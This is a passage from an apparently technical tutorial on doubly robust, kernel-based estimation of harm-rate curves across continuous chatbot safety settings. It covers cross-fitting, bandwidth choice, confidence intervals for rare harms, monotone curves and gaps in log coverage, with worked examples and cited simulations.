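5. Repeat for each t on a grid, such as 0.20, 0.25 and so on up to 0.80, to trace the harm curve.
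6. For the slope at t, estimate the curve a small distance η apart and divide: (β̂(t + η/2) − β̂(t − η/2)) / η.

If the estimated harm rate is 0.36% at a setting of 0.35 and 0.30% at 0.45, the estimated slope at 0.40 is −0.6 percentage points per unit of t, or −0.06 points for a move of 0.1. With a smaller η, the slope estimate follows the curve more closely, but random error in the two harm rates affects it more.

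Assigning rows to folds at random is appropriate only if the rows are independent, but deployment logs contain many rows from the same users. An operator should therefore keep all of a user's conversations in one fold. Otherwise the models are trained on conversations that closely resemble the ones they make predictions for. Folds can also overlap because different users send the same popular prompts. Colangelo and Lee suggest a more elaborate division into folds for data that cluster in more than one way, but they leave the formal theory to future work.

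They demonstrate the algorithm on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. T is the number of hours of training in the first year and Y is the percentage of weeks employed in the second. The sample has 4,024 participants and 40 covariates. With the lasso, the estimate at 400 hours is 47.0% of weeks employed. The slope there is 0.0211 percentage points per hour, so going from 320 to 480 hours, about one more month of training, adds 3.4 points. For all three machine learning methods they tried, the slope is positive below about 500 hours and negative around 1,500, a reversal that a straight-line model would have missed.

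### Estimating the treatment density

Most machine learning software predicts averages, whereas f(t|x) is a density. Colangelo and Lee turn the density into an average by choosing a kernel g with its own bandwidth, h₁. For each row they compute g_h₁(Tᵢ − t), which is large if the conversation ran near t and close to zero if it ran far away. They then predict this number from X with an ordinary regression:

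f̂(t|x) = predicted value of g_h₁(T − t) for X = x

This works because the true average of g_h₁(T − t) among conversations of kind x is ∫ g_h₁(s − t) f(s|x) ds, which approaches f(t|x) as h₁ shrinks. Any method that predicts averages will do, including the lasso, random forests and neural networks. The target changes with t, so each setting needs its own regression. With five folds, the 13 settings in the grid above require 65 density regressions.

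The estimator divides by f̂, a regression prediction that can be close to zero or even negative. In the example row, reducing f̂ from 0.8 to 0.08 would raise the weight from 7 to 70. If f̂ were −0.05, the weight would be −112.5, and a harmful conversation would *lower* the estimated total by about 111. One such row could badly distort an estimate based on a few hundred harmful conversations.

One remedy is a floor, which replaces any density estimate below some small δ with δ. With δ = 0.1 and h = 0.1, no weight can exceed 75. Conversations whose true density is below δ then get too little weight, so the estimate relies more on γ̂ for those conversations.

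For a single continuous setting, Colangelo and Lee also propose estimating 1/f directly. They estimate what share of conversations of kind x ran at or below each setting, then measure how far the setting must move to include a slightly larger share. Suppose 49% of such conversations ran at or below 0.400 and 51% at or below 0.425. Including another 2% took a move of 0.025, so 1/f is about 0.025/0.02 = 1.25 and f is about 0.8. The result is always positive, and the method never divides by a small estimate of f.

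A simpler approach is to predict the mean and spread of T from X, with the stronger assumption that the remaining variation has the same shape for every X. Bonvini and Kennedy (2026) reanalyse the Job Corps data this way in *Fast convergence rates for dose-response estimation*, with a density model that Kennedy and colleagues had used earlier. The model needs only two regressions per fold, and one fit gives the density at every t. The assumption suits a setting that varies smoothly around a level predictable from X. It would fail if, for example, enterprise accounts all ran at either 0.3 or 0.7 while free accounts ran everywhere in between.

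These methods address errors in f̂. If the true density is close to zero, the log contains almost no conversations of that kind near t, and improving the density estimator does not fix that. A later section covers that case.

### Why only the product of the errors remains

The estimator's main advantage follows from a short calculation. Consider conversations of one kind, x, and treat γ̂ and f̂ as fixed functions. The average of K_h(T − t) × (Y − γ̂(t,x)) among them is

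∫ K_h(s − t) (γ(s,x) − γ̂(t,x)) f(s|x) ds

As h shrinks, the kernel concentrates on s = t and the integral approaches f(t|x) × (γ(t,x) − γ̂(t,x)). Dividing by f̂ and adding the prediction gives the average of ψ for this kind of conversation, with the arguments dropped for brevity:

γ̂ + (f/f̂)(γ − γ̂)

The correct answer is γ. Subtracting it leaves

(γ̂ − γ) − (f/f̂)(γ̂ − γ) = (γ̂ − γ)(f̂ − f)/f̂

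Averaging over all conversations gives the limiting error of β̂(t):

E[(γ̂ − γ)(f̂ − f)/f̂]

The estimator is "doubly robust", meaning that if either model is exactly right, one of the two differences is zero and so is the error. If both models are slightly wrong, the error is the product of two small numbers. Suppose γ̂ is 20% too high and f̂ is 10% too high for every kind of conversation. The remaining error is 0.2 × 0.1/1.1, or about 1.8% of the harm rate. Outcome prediction alone would be 20% too high, and inverse weighting alone about 9% too low. Halving both models' errors cuts the combined error to roughly a quarter.

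An average error of 20% could include much larger errors for high-risk conversations. These matter most because they would account for 2,400 of the 2,832 harmful conversations in the invented log if all traffic ran at the lenient setting.

Suppose the outcome model predicts 1% instead of 4% for this group, and the density model estimates that a quarter of them ran at that setting instead of a sixth. The remaining error for the group is −3% × (1/4 − 1/6)/(1/4) = −1 percentage point. This lowers the overall estimate from 0.472% to 0.372%, a drop of 0.1 points, or about a fifth of the true rate. The two models tend to be wrong about the same conversations, because both have the least data on kinds of conversation that rarely ran near t.

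Kennedy and colleagues work out how accurate the two models must be. With the usual choice of bandwidth, the error in a smooth curve shrinks like n^(−2/5) even when both models are perfect. The product of the models' errors becomes negligible if it shrinks faster than that, for example if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/5). For a comparison of two fixed settings, the corresponding rate is n^(−1/4), which is stricter because the comparison's sampling error shrinks faster than the curve's. One accurate model can also make up for a poor one. For example, with a million rows and ignoring constants, model errors of n^(−2/5) and n^(−1/10) are about 0.004 and 0.25. Their product is 0.001, a quarter of the curve's own error of 0.004. But Kennedy and colleagues warn that fully flexible models with several continuous covariates typically won't reach even the n^(−1/5) rate.

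### What cross-fitting removes, and what it cannot

The calculation above treated γ̂ and f̂ as fixed, which is valid only if they were fitted on different rows from the ones they are applied to. A random forest trained on the harmful conversation in the earlier example might predict 0.6 for that row instead of 0.01, which would reduce the prediction error from 0.99 to 0.4. The correction uses errors inside the window to estimate the errors for similar conversations elsewhere, so memorised rows make the model look too accurate and the correction too small.

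Colangelo and Lee measured this in simulations with 100 covariates and a true value of zero. The figures below are for 1,000 rows and a mid-sized bandwidth.

| | Bias, no cross-fitting | Bias, five folds | 95% intervals containing the truth, no cross-fitting | The same, five folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.096 | 0.017 | 76.9% | 94.8% |
| Lasso | 0.018 | 0.018 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Neural network | −0.082 | −0.084 | 94.9% | 94.6% |

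Cross-fitting removed most of the forest's bias. It hardly affected the other two, which had apparently not overfitted, so the neural network's bias must have another source.

Splitting also leaves fewer rows for fitting. With 500 rows, two folds and the narrowest bandwidth, the lasso's typical error was 86.5, compared with 0.195 without splitting. A few near-zero density estimates could produce an error that large. Using five folds instead of two lets each model train on 80% of the data rather than 50%, which matters when harmful rows are scarce.

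The choice of learning method can also change the estimate. Ahrens and colleagues revisit a study of how pay affects how quickly jobs are filled on MTurk, an online labour platform, where some covariates come from the text of the job postings. Reasonable learning methods gave estimates that differed enough to change the economic conclusion. An operator whose covariates include prompt text should therefore compare several methods, and several random splits into folds.

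These steps do not correct for a missing confounder. Suppose the operator of the invented log had never recorded the risk label. X would then be empty, the best possible outcome model would be the raw harm rate at each setting, and the best density model would be each setting's share of traffic. Both models would be exactly right given the recorded data, yet the estimator would return 0.158% for the lenient setting and 0.51% for the strict one, so strictness would still appear to cause harm. With 600,000 rows the confidence intervals would be narrow, and cross-fitting would not reveal the problem. The estimator recovers E[γ(t, X)] for whatever X the log contains, and this equals β(t) only if unconfoundedness holds.

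### Why the kernel is a choice

Statisticians often derive corrections like the one in ψ from an influence function, which measures how much a quantity changes when the population gains a tiny extra share of cases like one particular row. The harm rate at one of two fixed settings has only one influence function, so every sufficiently accurate estimator of that rate has the same influence function in large samples, whatever type of model it uses.

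A point on a continuous curve has no such unique answer. If the setting is truly continuous, the probability that a conversation ran at exactly t is zero. Rows at other settings are informative about β(t) only if we assume that harm changes smoothly, and the formal influence of a row at exactly t is infinite.

Colangelo and Lee handle this by adding a narrow cluster of cases around the row instead of a single point. The derivative of β(t) with respect to the cluster's share is

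γ(t,X) − β(t) + [(Y − γ(t,X)) / f(t|X)] × (density of the cluster at t)

The last factor depends on the cluster's shape. If the cluster has the shape of the kernel, the factor is K_h(T − t) and the formula gives the moment in ψ. For the example row, a flat cluster of the same width would change the factor from 5.625 to 5 and the row's weight from 7.03 to 6.25. Polynomials and other basis functions lead to a different correction, in which f does not appear explicitly. We cannot determine from the data which shape is correct, because each is a different way of using nearby settings as evidence about t.

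This also limits precision. Kennedy and colleagues note that no estimator's error can shrink as fast as 1/√n without assuming a specific formula for the curve. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data at the n^(−2/5) rate, compared with four times as much at the 1/√n rate.

### Regressing a pseudo-outcome on the setting

Kennedy and colleagues reach the same curve by a different route. They evaluate the models at the setting where each conversation actually ran, and construct a pseudo-outcome:

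ξ = [f̄(T) / f̂(T|X)] × (Y − γ̂(T,X)) + m̂(T)

Here f̄(T) is the average of f̂(T|x) over all the covariates in the log, and m̂(T) is the same average of γ̂(T,x). If either model is right, the average of ξ among conversations that ran at t is β(t), so the analyst can estimate β(t) by fitting a smooth curve of ξ against T with standard regression software. Kennedy and colleagues use local linear regression, which fits a short straight line around each t.

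Suppose the example row has f̄ = 1.2 and m̂ = 0.004, with γ̂ and f̂ as before. If the conversation was harmful, ξ = 1.5 × 0.99 + 0.004 = 1.49. A simple kernel average around t would multiply this by about 5.625/1.2 = 4.69, giving 6.98, almost the same as the 6.97 from Colangelo and Lee's moment. The methods differ more in how they use rows far from t. Colangelo and Lee's method directly averages predictions at t over every row, while the pseudo-outcome includes those predictions through m̂.

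Kennedy and colleagues tested their estimator on 500 simulated data sets of 10,000 rows with a yes-or-no outcome. The table gives the average bias across the curve, in percentage points.

| Which model is right | Neither | Density only | Outcome only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome prediction | 2.65 | 2.65 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Inverse weighting | 2.36 | 0.33 | 2.36 | 0.33 |
| Doubly robust | 1.81 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

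The doubly robust estimator had little bias as long as at least one model was right. When both were wrong, it did only slightly better than the alternatives. The protection also reduced precision, and with both models right, the estimator's typical total error was 0.78 points, compared with 0.47 for outcome prediction alone. An operator who knew that the outcome model was right would do better without the correction, but operators can seldom know that.

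Bonvini and Kennedy see an advantage in the pseudo-outcome when the harm curve is smoother than the treatment density, because the second regression can exploit the curve's smoothness. It is less clear that Colangelo and Lee's estimator can. This condition may often hold in deployment logs, since harm may change gradually with the setting while operators' preference for round numbers such as 0.5 creates peaks in the density. An advantage of Colangelo and Lee's estimator is that it targets β(t) directly at each setting of interest. Either estimator can produce a negative harm rate when some densities are small, but Kennedy and colleagues provide a variant that always stays between 0 and 1.

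### Correcting the remaining error

Bonvini and Kennedy (2022) go further by estimating the product of the two models' errors and subtracting it. Their second-order correction uses pairs of conversations near t. It multiplies the error in predicting harm for one conversation by the error in the density weight for the other, and gives more influence to pairs with similar covariates. If γ̂ and f̂ tend to be wrong for the same kinds of conversation, these products don't average out to zero, and their average estimates the remaining bias. Third-order and higher corrections use larger groups of conversations to reduce errors in the similarity measure.

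The benefit is that the models can be less accurate. Bonvini and Kennedy compare each estimator with an ideal one that knows the true γ and f. Let d be the number of covariates, α the smoothness of the harm curve, and s the smoothness of both models in X, where smoothness is roughly the number of derivatives a function has. The pseudo-outcome estimator matches the ideal rate if

s ≥ dα/(2α + 1)

With enough higher-order corrections, the requirement drops to s ≥ d/4 if the density is at least as smooth in t as the harm curve. For 20 covariates and α = 2, this lowers the required smoothness from 8 to 5. The authors know of no estimator with a faster rate under these smoothness assumptions, though nobody has proved that a faster rate is impossible.

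Bonvini and Kennedy also ran 1,000 simulations with 5,000 rows and 20 covariates. When the outcome model was right, the corrections made little difference. When it left out an important interaction or came from an untuned random forest, the second- and third-order estimators had smaller errors at the settings where the simpler estimators did worst. They caution that a careful analyst might have noticed and fixed those faults, which would make the corrections less useful.

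For most operators, the simpler estimators are still the practical choice. The higher-order versions require the analyst to choose how detailed the similarity measure should be, and there is no established way to choose this from the data. Too much detail made the calculations numerically unstable. The higher-order versions require less smoothness, but with the 1,025 covariates in Kireyev's data and α = 2, the requirement only falls from 410 derivatives to about 256. Neither is plausible for text unless harm and the choice of setting depend on far fewer features of the prompt.

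## Bandwidth, confidence intervals and rare harms

Even with two perfect prediction models, β̂(t) would differ from β(t) for two reasons. Only a fraction of the logged conversations ran near t, so chance affects the estimate. Most of these ran at settings slightly different from t, where the harm rate may also differ. A larger bandwidth h reduces the effect of chance by including more conversations, but the added conversations ran further from t.

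### The limit theorem

Colangelo and Lee work out the size of both errors. In a large log of independent conversations,

√(nh) × (β̂(t) − β(t) − h²B) is approximately normal, with mean 0 and variance V

V = E[ var(Y | T = t, X) / f(t|X) ] × ∫k(u)² du

B = E[ ½ ∂²γ/∂t² + (∂γ/∂t)(∂f/∂t)/f ] × ∫u²k(u) du

Here k is the shape of the kernel before h rescales it. For the Epanechnikov kernel, ∫k² = 0.6 and ∫u²k = 0.2. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is √(V/(nh)). The bias, h²B, comes from using other settings as evidence about t. The theorem applies to settings inside the logged range, and it requires the product of the two models' errors to be small compared with 1/√(nh).

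The variance of a yes-or-no harm label is γ(1 − γ), which is almost equal to γ when harm is rare. Because the estimator divides by f, it is less precise if some kinds of conversation seldom ran near t. For example, a log might contain a million conversations, of which 10% are high-risk with a harm rate of 1% and the rest have a harm rate of 0.02%. With h = 0.05, the standard error is 0.012 percentage points if f = 1 for both kinds. It rises to 0.035 points, about three times as large, if f falls to 0.1 for the high-risk conversations.

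The bias has two sources. If the harm curve bends at t, the average over a window around t differs from the value at t. If the curve slopes and the log has more conversations on one side of t than on the other, the estimate is pulled towards the harm rate on the side with more conversations. For example, many operators choose round numbers, so a window around 0.43 might contain mostly conversations that ran at 0.40. If harm falls with strictness, the estimate at 0.43 would be too high.

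### How many conversations rare harms require

Suppose a million conversations ran at settings spread evenly between 0 and 1, regardless of their covariates, so that f = 1. With h = 0.05, about 100,000 conversations fall inside the window, and nh = 50,000. At a harm rate of 0.1%, V = 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006, and the standard error is √(0.0006/50,000) = 0.00011, or 0.011 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 0.079% to 0.121%.

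| Harm rate | Harmful conversations in the window | Standard error (percentage points) | Standard error as a share of the rate | Conversations needed to cut that share to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.034 | 3.4% | 120,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.011 | 11% | 1.2 million |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.0035 | 35% | 12 million |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 1 | 0.0011 | 110% | 120 million |

The number of harmful conversations in the window determines the relative precision, so adding only harmless ones would not improve it. If the window contains m harmful conversations, the standard error is about √(1.2/m) times the harm rate. An operator who wants a standard error of a tenth of the rate therefore needs about 120 harmful conversations near t.

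At one harm in 100,000, the formula becomes unreliable. The window contains one harmful conversation on average, and in 37% of such logs it contains none. In those logs, the correction in the estimator cancels the predictions almost exactly, so the estimated harm rate is close to zero. Its estimated standard error is also close to zero, because the software calculates it from the same harmless rows. The operator would see a narrow interval around zero when the log contains the least evidence.

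Errors in the harm labels make the estimates even less precise. With the judge from the earlier example, which has 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, a true harm rate of 0.1% gives a judged rate of 0.18%. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, the standard error is 0.018 percentage points instead of 0.011, even if the operator knows the judge's error rates exactly. At a true rate of one harm in 100,000, false alarms outnumber detected harms by 125 to one, and the standard error is about 14 times the true rate.

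### Repeated users

The theorem assumes that rows are independent draws, but most chatbot logs contain many conversations from the same people. Someone who gets one harmful answer is more likely than average to seek another, so harmful conversations cluster by user. If 20 users each produced five of the 100 harmful conversations in the window, the log would hold 20 independent pieces of evidence about harm instead of 100. The true variance would be about five times the formula's, and the true standard error would be 0.024 points instead of 0.011.

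Collecting more conversations from the same users would not solve this. The analyst should add up each user's contributions to the estimate and compute the standard error from those totals. Putting all of a user's conversations in one fold, as the previous section recommended, is a separate precaution that does not correct the standard error.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The expected squared error at t is the squared bias plus the variance, h⁴B² + V/(nh). The bandwidth that minimises it is

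h* = (V / (4B²))^(1/5) × n^(−1/5)

Suppose the harm rate in the log of a million conversations falls to a quarter of its value each time t rises by 0.2. At the setting where the harm rate is 0.1%, B is 0.0048 and h* is 0.092. The standard error and bias are then 0.0081 and 0.0040 percentage points, respectively.

At h*, V/(nh) always equals 4h⁴B², so the bias is half the standard error. An ordinary 95% interval ignores the bias and therefore contains the true harm rate only about 92% of the time. More data will not bring this up to 95%, because the bias and the standard error both shrink like n^(−2/5) and their ratio stays the same.

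The problem can be worse if the operator uses one bandwidth for the whole curve. Where |B| is three times its typical size, the bias is 1.5 standard errors, and the interval contains the true value only about 68% of the time. For a filter threshold, |B| is most likely to be this large at the edge of a cluster of risk scores, where the slope of the harm curve changes quickly.

The traditional remedy is undersmoothing, which means choosing a bandwidth smaller than h* so that the bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error. This requires h²√(nh) to go to zero as the number of conversations n grows, but that condition does not determine h for any particular n. Takatsu and Westling (2022), in *Debiased inference for a covariate-adjusted regression function*, note that analysts often divide the selected bandwidth by n^(1/10), log(n) or log(log(n)), and that there is no consensus on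 which to use. With a million conversations, dividing by n^(1/10) would shrink the bandwidth from 0.092 to 0.023 and raise the standard error from 0.0081 points to 0.016. Dividing by log(n) would give a bandwidth of 0.0067 and a standard error of 0.030, and dividing by log(log(n)) would give 0.035 and 0.013. An operator could therefore more than double the width of the interval by switching from log(log(n)) to log(n).

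The optimal window is wider when harm is rarer. If V and B both fall in proportion to the harm rate, h* is proportional to the rate to the power −1/5. At one harm in 100,000, h* for the same log would be about 0.23, so the window would cover almost half of the scale. Even with this window, the standard error would be about 51% of the rate and the bias about 26%.

The formula for h* contains V and B, which the analyst has to estimate with a preliminary bandwidth. When only a few harmful conversations lie near t, the estimate of B can be very poor, so reporting the curve at several bandwidths and checking whether the conclusion changes is sensible.

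### Whole curves and slopes

A pointwise 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the truth at the one setting it describes, so the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of settings. With h = 0.05, the windows around 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8 do not overlap, so the seven estimates are nearly independent. The probability that all seven intervals contain the truth is therefore 0.95⁷, or about 70%. An operator who searches the curve for the safest setting needs a uniform band, which contains the entire curve 95% of the time. For these seven settings, the multiplier on the standard error would rise from 1.96 to about 2.68.

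On a finer grid the windows overlap, and the multiplier depends on how strongly neighbouring estimates move together. Colangelo and Lee compute it with a multiplier bootstrap. They give each row a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, recompute the curve, and record its largest deviation from the original curve, measured in standard errors. The multiplier is the 95th percentile of these deviations over many repetitions. Giving all of a user's rows the same random weight would be a natural way to account for users who appear more than once. The bands require the models to be accurate at all settings at once, a condition Colangelo and Lee did not verify for random forests or neural networks.

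Slopes are harder to estimate than levels because they come from dividing a small difference between two noisy numbers by a small distance. If that distance is small compared with h, the standard error of the slope is

√( E[var(Y | T = t, X)/f(t|X)] × ∫k′(u)² du / (nh³) )

For the Epanechnikov kernel, ∫k′² = 1.5. In the running example with h = 0.05, the slope at a harm rate of 0.1% is −0.69 percentage points per unit of t, with a standard error of 0.35. The slope is therefore known only to within 50%, while the same log gives the harm rate to within 11%. Reducing the slope's error to 10% would take about 25 million conversations. Even with the best bandwidth for slopes, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data, compared with 5.7 times for the harm rate.

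Comparing settings further apart is easier. If the estimated harm rates at two settings 0.2 apart each have a standard error of 0.011 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.015 points, or 0.077 points per unit of t. The comparison gives the average slope between the settings instead of the slope at one of them, which is enough if the operator is considering a move of that size.

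### Simulations and Job Corps

Colangelo and Lee ran the simulations from the previous section at several bandwidths, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each combination of sample size, learning method and bandwidth. Each covariate had less influence on the treatment and the outcome than the one before it. They estimated the value of the curve 1.2t + t² at t = 0. They set the bandwidth to c × σ × n^(−0.2), where σ is the standard deviation of the treatment and n is the sample size. The optimal c was 1.43. The table shows results for 1,000 rows and five folds.

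| | c = 0.5 | c = 1.0 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso: typical error | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Lasso: intervals containing the truth | 95.6% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Random forest: typical error | 0.144 | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| Random forest: intervals containing the truth | 95.4% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| Neural network: typical error | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.158 |
| Neural network: intervals containing the truth | 96.5% | 94.6% | 92.8% |

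The widest bandwidth, which is close to the optimum, gave the smallest typical errors but the least reliable intervals. Their coverage was 92% to 93%, close to the 92% that theory predicts at h*. Undersmoothing to c = 1.0 restored coverage to about 95% but increased the typical error by 5% to 13%. These results are encouraging for outcomes that vary in every row, as this one did, but they don't show how the intervals behave when nearly every outcome is zero and a few harmful rows determine the estimate.

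In the Job Corps application, Colangelo and Lee started from a preliminary bandwidth of 563 hours of training and estimated the bandwidth h* that minimises the average squared error between 160 and 1,840 hours. They then multiplied it by 0.8 to undersmooth, which gave 419 hours for the lasso, 363 for the random forest and 318 for the neural network. This is mild undersmoothing. If the bias is half a standard error at h*, it is still 0.29 standard errors at 0.8h*, and a 95% confidence interval has about 94% coverage.

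For the lasso estimates at 400 hours given earlier, the standard error was 1.3 points for the level of employment, or about 3% of the estimate, and 0.0062 points per hour for the slope, or about 29%. The slope's relative standard error was therefore about ten times the level's, even though the outcome varied among the participants. The window is also very wide. With a bandwidth of 419 hours, people with as much as 819 hours of training contribute to the estimate at 400. The neural network produced the most erratic curve, which Colangelo and Lee attribute partly to its narrower bandwidth. They plot pointwise intervals, which don't give an overall confidence level for the rise and later fall of employment along the curve.

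### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Takatsu and Westling avoid undersmoothing by estimating the bias. They begin with Kennedy and colleagues' local linear regression of the pseudo-outcomes. Fitting a line removes the part of the bias that comes from uneven numbers of conversations on the two sides of t, which leaves the part due to curvature. To estimate the curvature, they fit a parabola to the pseudo-outcomes near t, with a second bandwidth b. They then subtract

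½ × h² × ∫u²k(u) du × (estimated second derivative at t)

If b = h and both shrink at the optimal rate, the estimated second derivative does not converge to the true one as the log grows. The intervals are still valid at the optimal bandwidth because the error in the derivative averages to zero and the new standard error accounts for it. They do not require a smoother harm curve than the original method assumed.

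With b = h and the Epanechnikov kernel, the correction raises the constant in the variance from 0.6 to 1.25, so the standard error grows by a factor of 1.44. In the running example, it would rise from 0.0081 to 0.012 points at h = 0.092. This is still smaller than the standard error from undersmoothing by any of the three rules above.

Takatsu and Westling compared the approaches on 1,000 simulated data sets per sample size, with four covariates, a common yes-or-no outcome and a curve with several sharp bends. Ordinary intervals often missed the true value at the bends. Undersmoothing fixed this but made the estimates much more variable, while the debiased intervals generally covered the true value well. Uniform bands needed more data. With bandwidths chosen by cross-validation, they contained the whole curve far too rarely in samples of fewer than 1,500. A plug-in rule based on estimates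 of V and B gave wider bandwidths and better bands, and Takatsu and Westling recommend it with b = h.

The method has also been applied to air pollution and deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2,132 American counties. Raising fine-particle pollution from 6 to 8 micrograms per cubic metre was associated with an estimated 10.3 more deaths per 100,000 people (95% interval 7.6 to 12.9). Below 4 and above 9 micrograms, where there were few counties, the estimates were too uncertain to tell whether deaths kept rising or levelled off. An operator should expect similarly uncertain estimates of harm at safety settings that few conversations used.

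Takatsu and Westling fit the prediction models on the full data, which limits how flexible the models can be. They note that cross-fitting would remove this limit. Wu and Cui (2026), in *Learning the Average Dose-Response Function with a Right-Censored Treatment*, combine the bias correction with cross-fitting. Their method is for treatments such as hospital stays, some of which are still in progress when data collection ends.

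### Curves that can only fall

An operator who knows that harm never rises with strictness doesn't need to choose a bandwidth. Westling, Gilbert and Carone (2018), in *Causal isotonic regression*, fit the monotone curve closest to the pseudo-outcomes. For a falling curve, the procedure goes through the settings in order and merges neighbouring settings wherever the average rises, until no rises remain. If four settings with equal numbers of conversations had harm rates of 0.20%, 0.12%, 0.14% and 0.08%, it would replace the middle two rates with 0.13%.

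The result depends only on the order of the settings. An analyst who recorded t² instead of t would get the same curve, as long as the prediction models also use only the order. This suits filter thresholds because the scale of a risk score is often arbitrary. A kernel, by contrast, treats the distance from 0.50 to 0.55 as equal to the distance from 0.90 to 0.95, even if the second step blocks far more requests. The method also works for a setting with only a few values, where it smooths out reversals among the separate doubly robust estimates. If the true curve is monotone, this never increases the largest error.

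The monotone estimate converges more slowly, at a rate of n^(−1/3), so halving its error takes eight times as much data. Its random error is symmetric around zero in large samples, which avoids the bias problem. In the running example, a 95% interval would be about ±0.030 percentage points, compared with ±0.023 for the debiased method. In simulations with 500 to 5,000 rows, Westling and colleagues found that the monotone estimate had less bias than the kernel estimate for most values of the treatment but a larger random error. The kernel intervals again had poor coverage where the curve bent sharply. Westling and colleagues also provide a cross-fitted version of the monotone estimate.

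Their basic interval requires an estimate of the curve's slope, which is hard to obtain. *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (Doss, 2025) avoids this by testing candidate values one at a time. To test whether the harm rate at t could be 0.1%, the analyst fits one monotone curve freely and another that must pass through 0.1% at t. If the second fits much worse, the analyst rejects 0.1%. The confidence interval contains all the values that are not rejected. One version of the procedure adapts to how flat the curve is. Where a monotone curve is completely flat, the estimate's error can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n, so this approach is especially useful if the setting has little or no effect.

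### Must harm fall as strictness rises?

If blocked requests do no harm and users don't react, the harm curve of a threshold cannot rise, because tightening only removes answers. Reactions can change this. As before, let m(c) be the share of requests scoring c that would end in harm if the model answered them, and p(c) the density of scores. Let r(c) be the share that would end in harm after a refusal, for example because the user rephrases the request and succeeds. If r(c) does not itself depend on the threshold, the slope of the harm curve is

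−(m(c) − r(c)) × p(c)

Tightening the filter reduces harm only where an answer is more likely than a refusal to lead to harm. In the replay example, 15% of the answers to requests scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 were harmful. If the filter refused these requests, and a third of the users who would have received a harmful answer got one on a second attempt, r would be 5%, and tightening would still reduce harm. Below a score of 0.6, only 0.06% of answers were harmful. If a refusal there provoked one user in a thousand to keep trying until the model gave a harmful answer, r would be 0.1%, and tightening further would increase harm. A reversal is therefore most plausible at very strict settings, where the filter refuses many harmless requests.

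The outcome also has to include harm from retries. If a refused user tries again in a new conversation, any resulting harm appears in a different row, so a curve based on single conversations could fall steadily even while total harm rose. Measuring harm per user over the following day, for example, would capture most quick retries.

Doss points out that an unexpected rise or fall in an estimated curve can indicate missing confounders. Forcing the curve to be monotone would hide that sign. In the first section's log, strictness appears to raise harm if the operator has not recorded the risk label. If the operator required harm to fall with strictness, the procedure would merge the two settings and estimate a harm rate of 0.217% for both. The operator would conclude that strictness made no difference, when it cut harm by three quarters. An analyst should estimate the unrestricted curve first.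 If it rises by more than chance can explain, the analyst should look for missing confounders and retries before imposing a falling curve.

### Testing for any effect at all

Sometimes the operator only wants to know whether the setting affects harm. Doss, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A nonparametric doubly robust test for a continuous treatment effect*, test whether the whole curve is flat. They estimate the curve with a kernel and add up its squared distance from a single constant harm rate, also estimated, across all settings. Smoothing bias doesn't distort the test when the true curve is flat, because averaging a flat curve over a window gives the same flat curve. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples rows, gives the wrong reference distribution for this distance, so they use the wild bootstrap. The p-values remain valid if one of the two prediction models is wrong.

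The test avoids dividing the settings into a few broad groups, a step that can discard much of the evidence. It is particularly good at detecting curves with pronounced peaks or valleys. Doss and colleagues compare it with a test that Ted Westling developed separately, which uses the effect accumulated from the lowest setting upwards. Westling's test more easily handles treatments that cluster at a few values and vary continuously elsewhere, as safety settings may. Tests of this kind also tend to detect steady trends well, including the steady fall that most operators expect.

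Rejecting a flat curve doesn't show whether strictness raises or lowers harm, and a missing confounder can cause a rejection even if the setting has no effect. When harm is rare, failing to reject is also weak evidence that the setting doesn't matter. At one harm per 100,000 conversations, a log of a million contains about ten harmful ones. If the curve were flat and the settings evenly spread, the split of those ten between the stricter and more lenient halves of the scale would be 7 to 3 or more uneven 34% of the time. If the harm rate in the stricter half were half that in the lenient half, the expected split would be 6.7 to 3.3.

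## Settings the log does not cover

A larger log can make up for a low treatment density, f(t|x), but not for a density of zero. If conversations of kind x never ran near setting t, no amount of data from the same system will show their harm rate there. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, argue that true zeros are very rare in practice, because even when guidelines rule out a treatment, some patients don't follow them. Software applies its rules without exception, so zeros are much more likely in deployment logs.

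### How gaps arise

An operator may run one global setting at a time, such as a threshold of 0.8 until 1 March and 0.7 afterwards. X includes the date, and each date has only one setting, so overlap fails completely. Leaving the date out of X restores overlap, but the analyst must then assume that similar prompts were equally prone to harm before and after the change. Ring and Schomaker describe dropping a covariate as a trade-off between bias from missing overlap and bias from confounding. If the operator had switched between the two thresholds several times a month, the analyst could compare them while adjusting for the month.

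When each account tier has one fixed setting, the log has two kinds of gap. Suppose enterprise accounts run at 0.3, free accounts at 0.5 and teenagers' accounts at 0.7. No conversation ran at 0.4, so the harm rate there can only be estimated by interpolation. No enterprise conversation ran at 0.5 or 0.7, so the log has no data on how enterprise users would behave under the other tiers' settings.

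A rule can also compute the setting from logged inputs, such as t = 0.3 + 0.4 × risk score. This removes hidden confounding, because the setting never varies among conversations with the same X and so cannot be related to anything missing from the log. But it also removes overlap, because each kind of conversation has only one setting. If the setting does vary among conversations with the same X, something outside X caused the variation. A random rollout would provide overlap without confounding, whereas a moderator's hunch would provide overlap but bring back confounding. Cutoffs in a rule allow a narrower comparison, between conversations just on either side of them. Predictable decisions cause the same problem even without an explicit rule. For example, one chatbot's refusals were too predictable for a study of this kind.

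### What a gap does to the estimate

In the earlier log of a million conversations, 10% are high-risk and the overall harm rate is 0.118%. With h = 0.05, the results at one setting vary with the density of high-risk conversations there, as follows.

| Density of high-risk conversations near t | High-risk conversations in the window | Harmful ones among them, on average | Most that one of these can add to the estimate (percentage points) | Standard error (percentage points) |
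|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.0015 | 0.012 |
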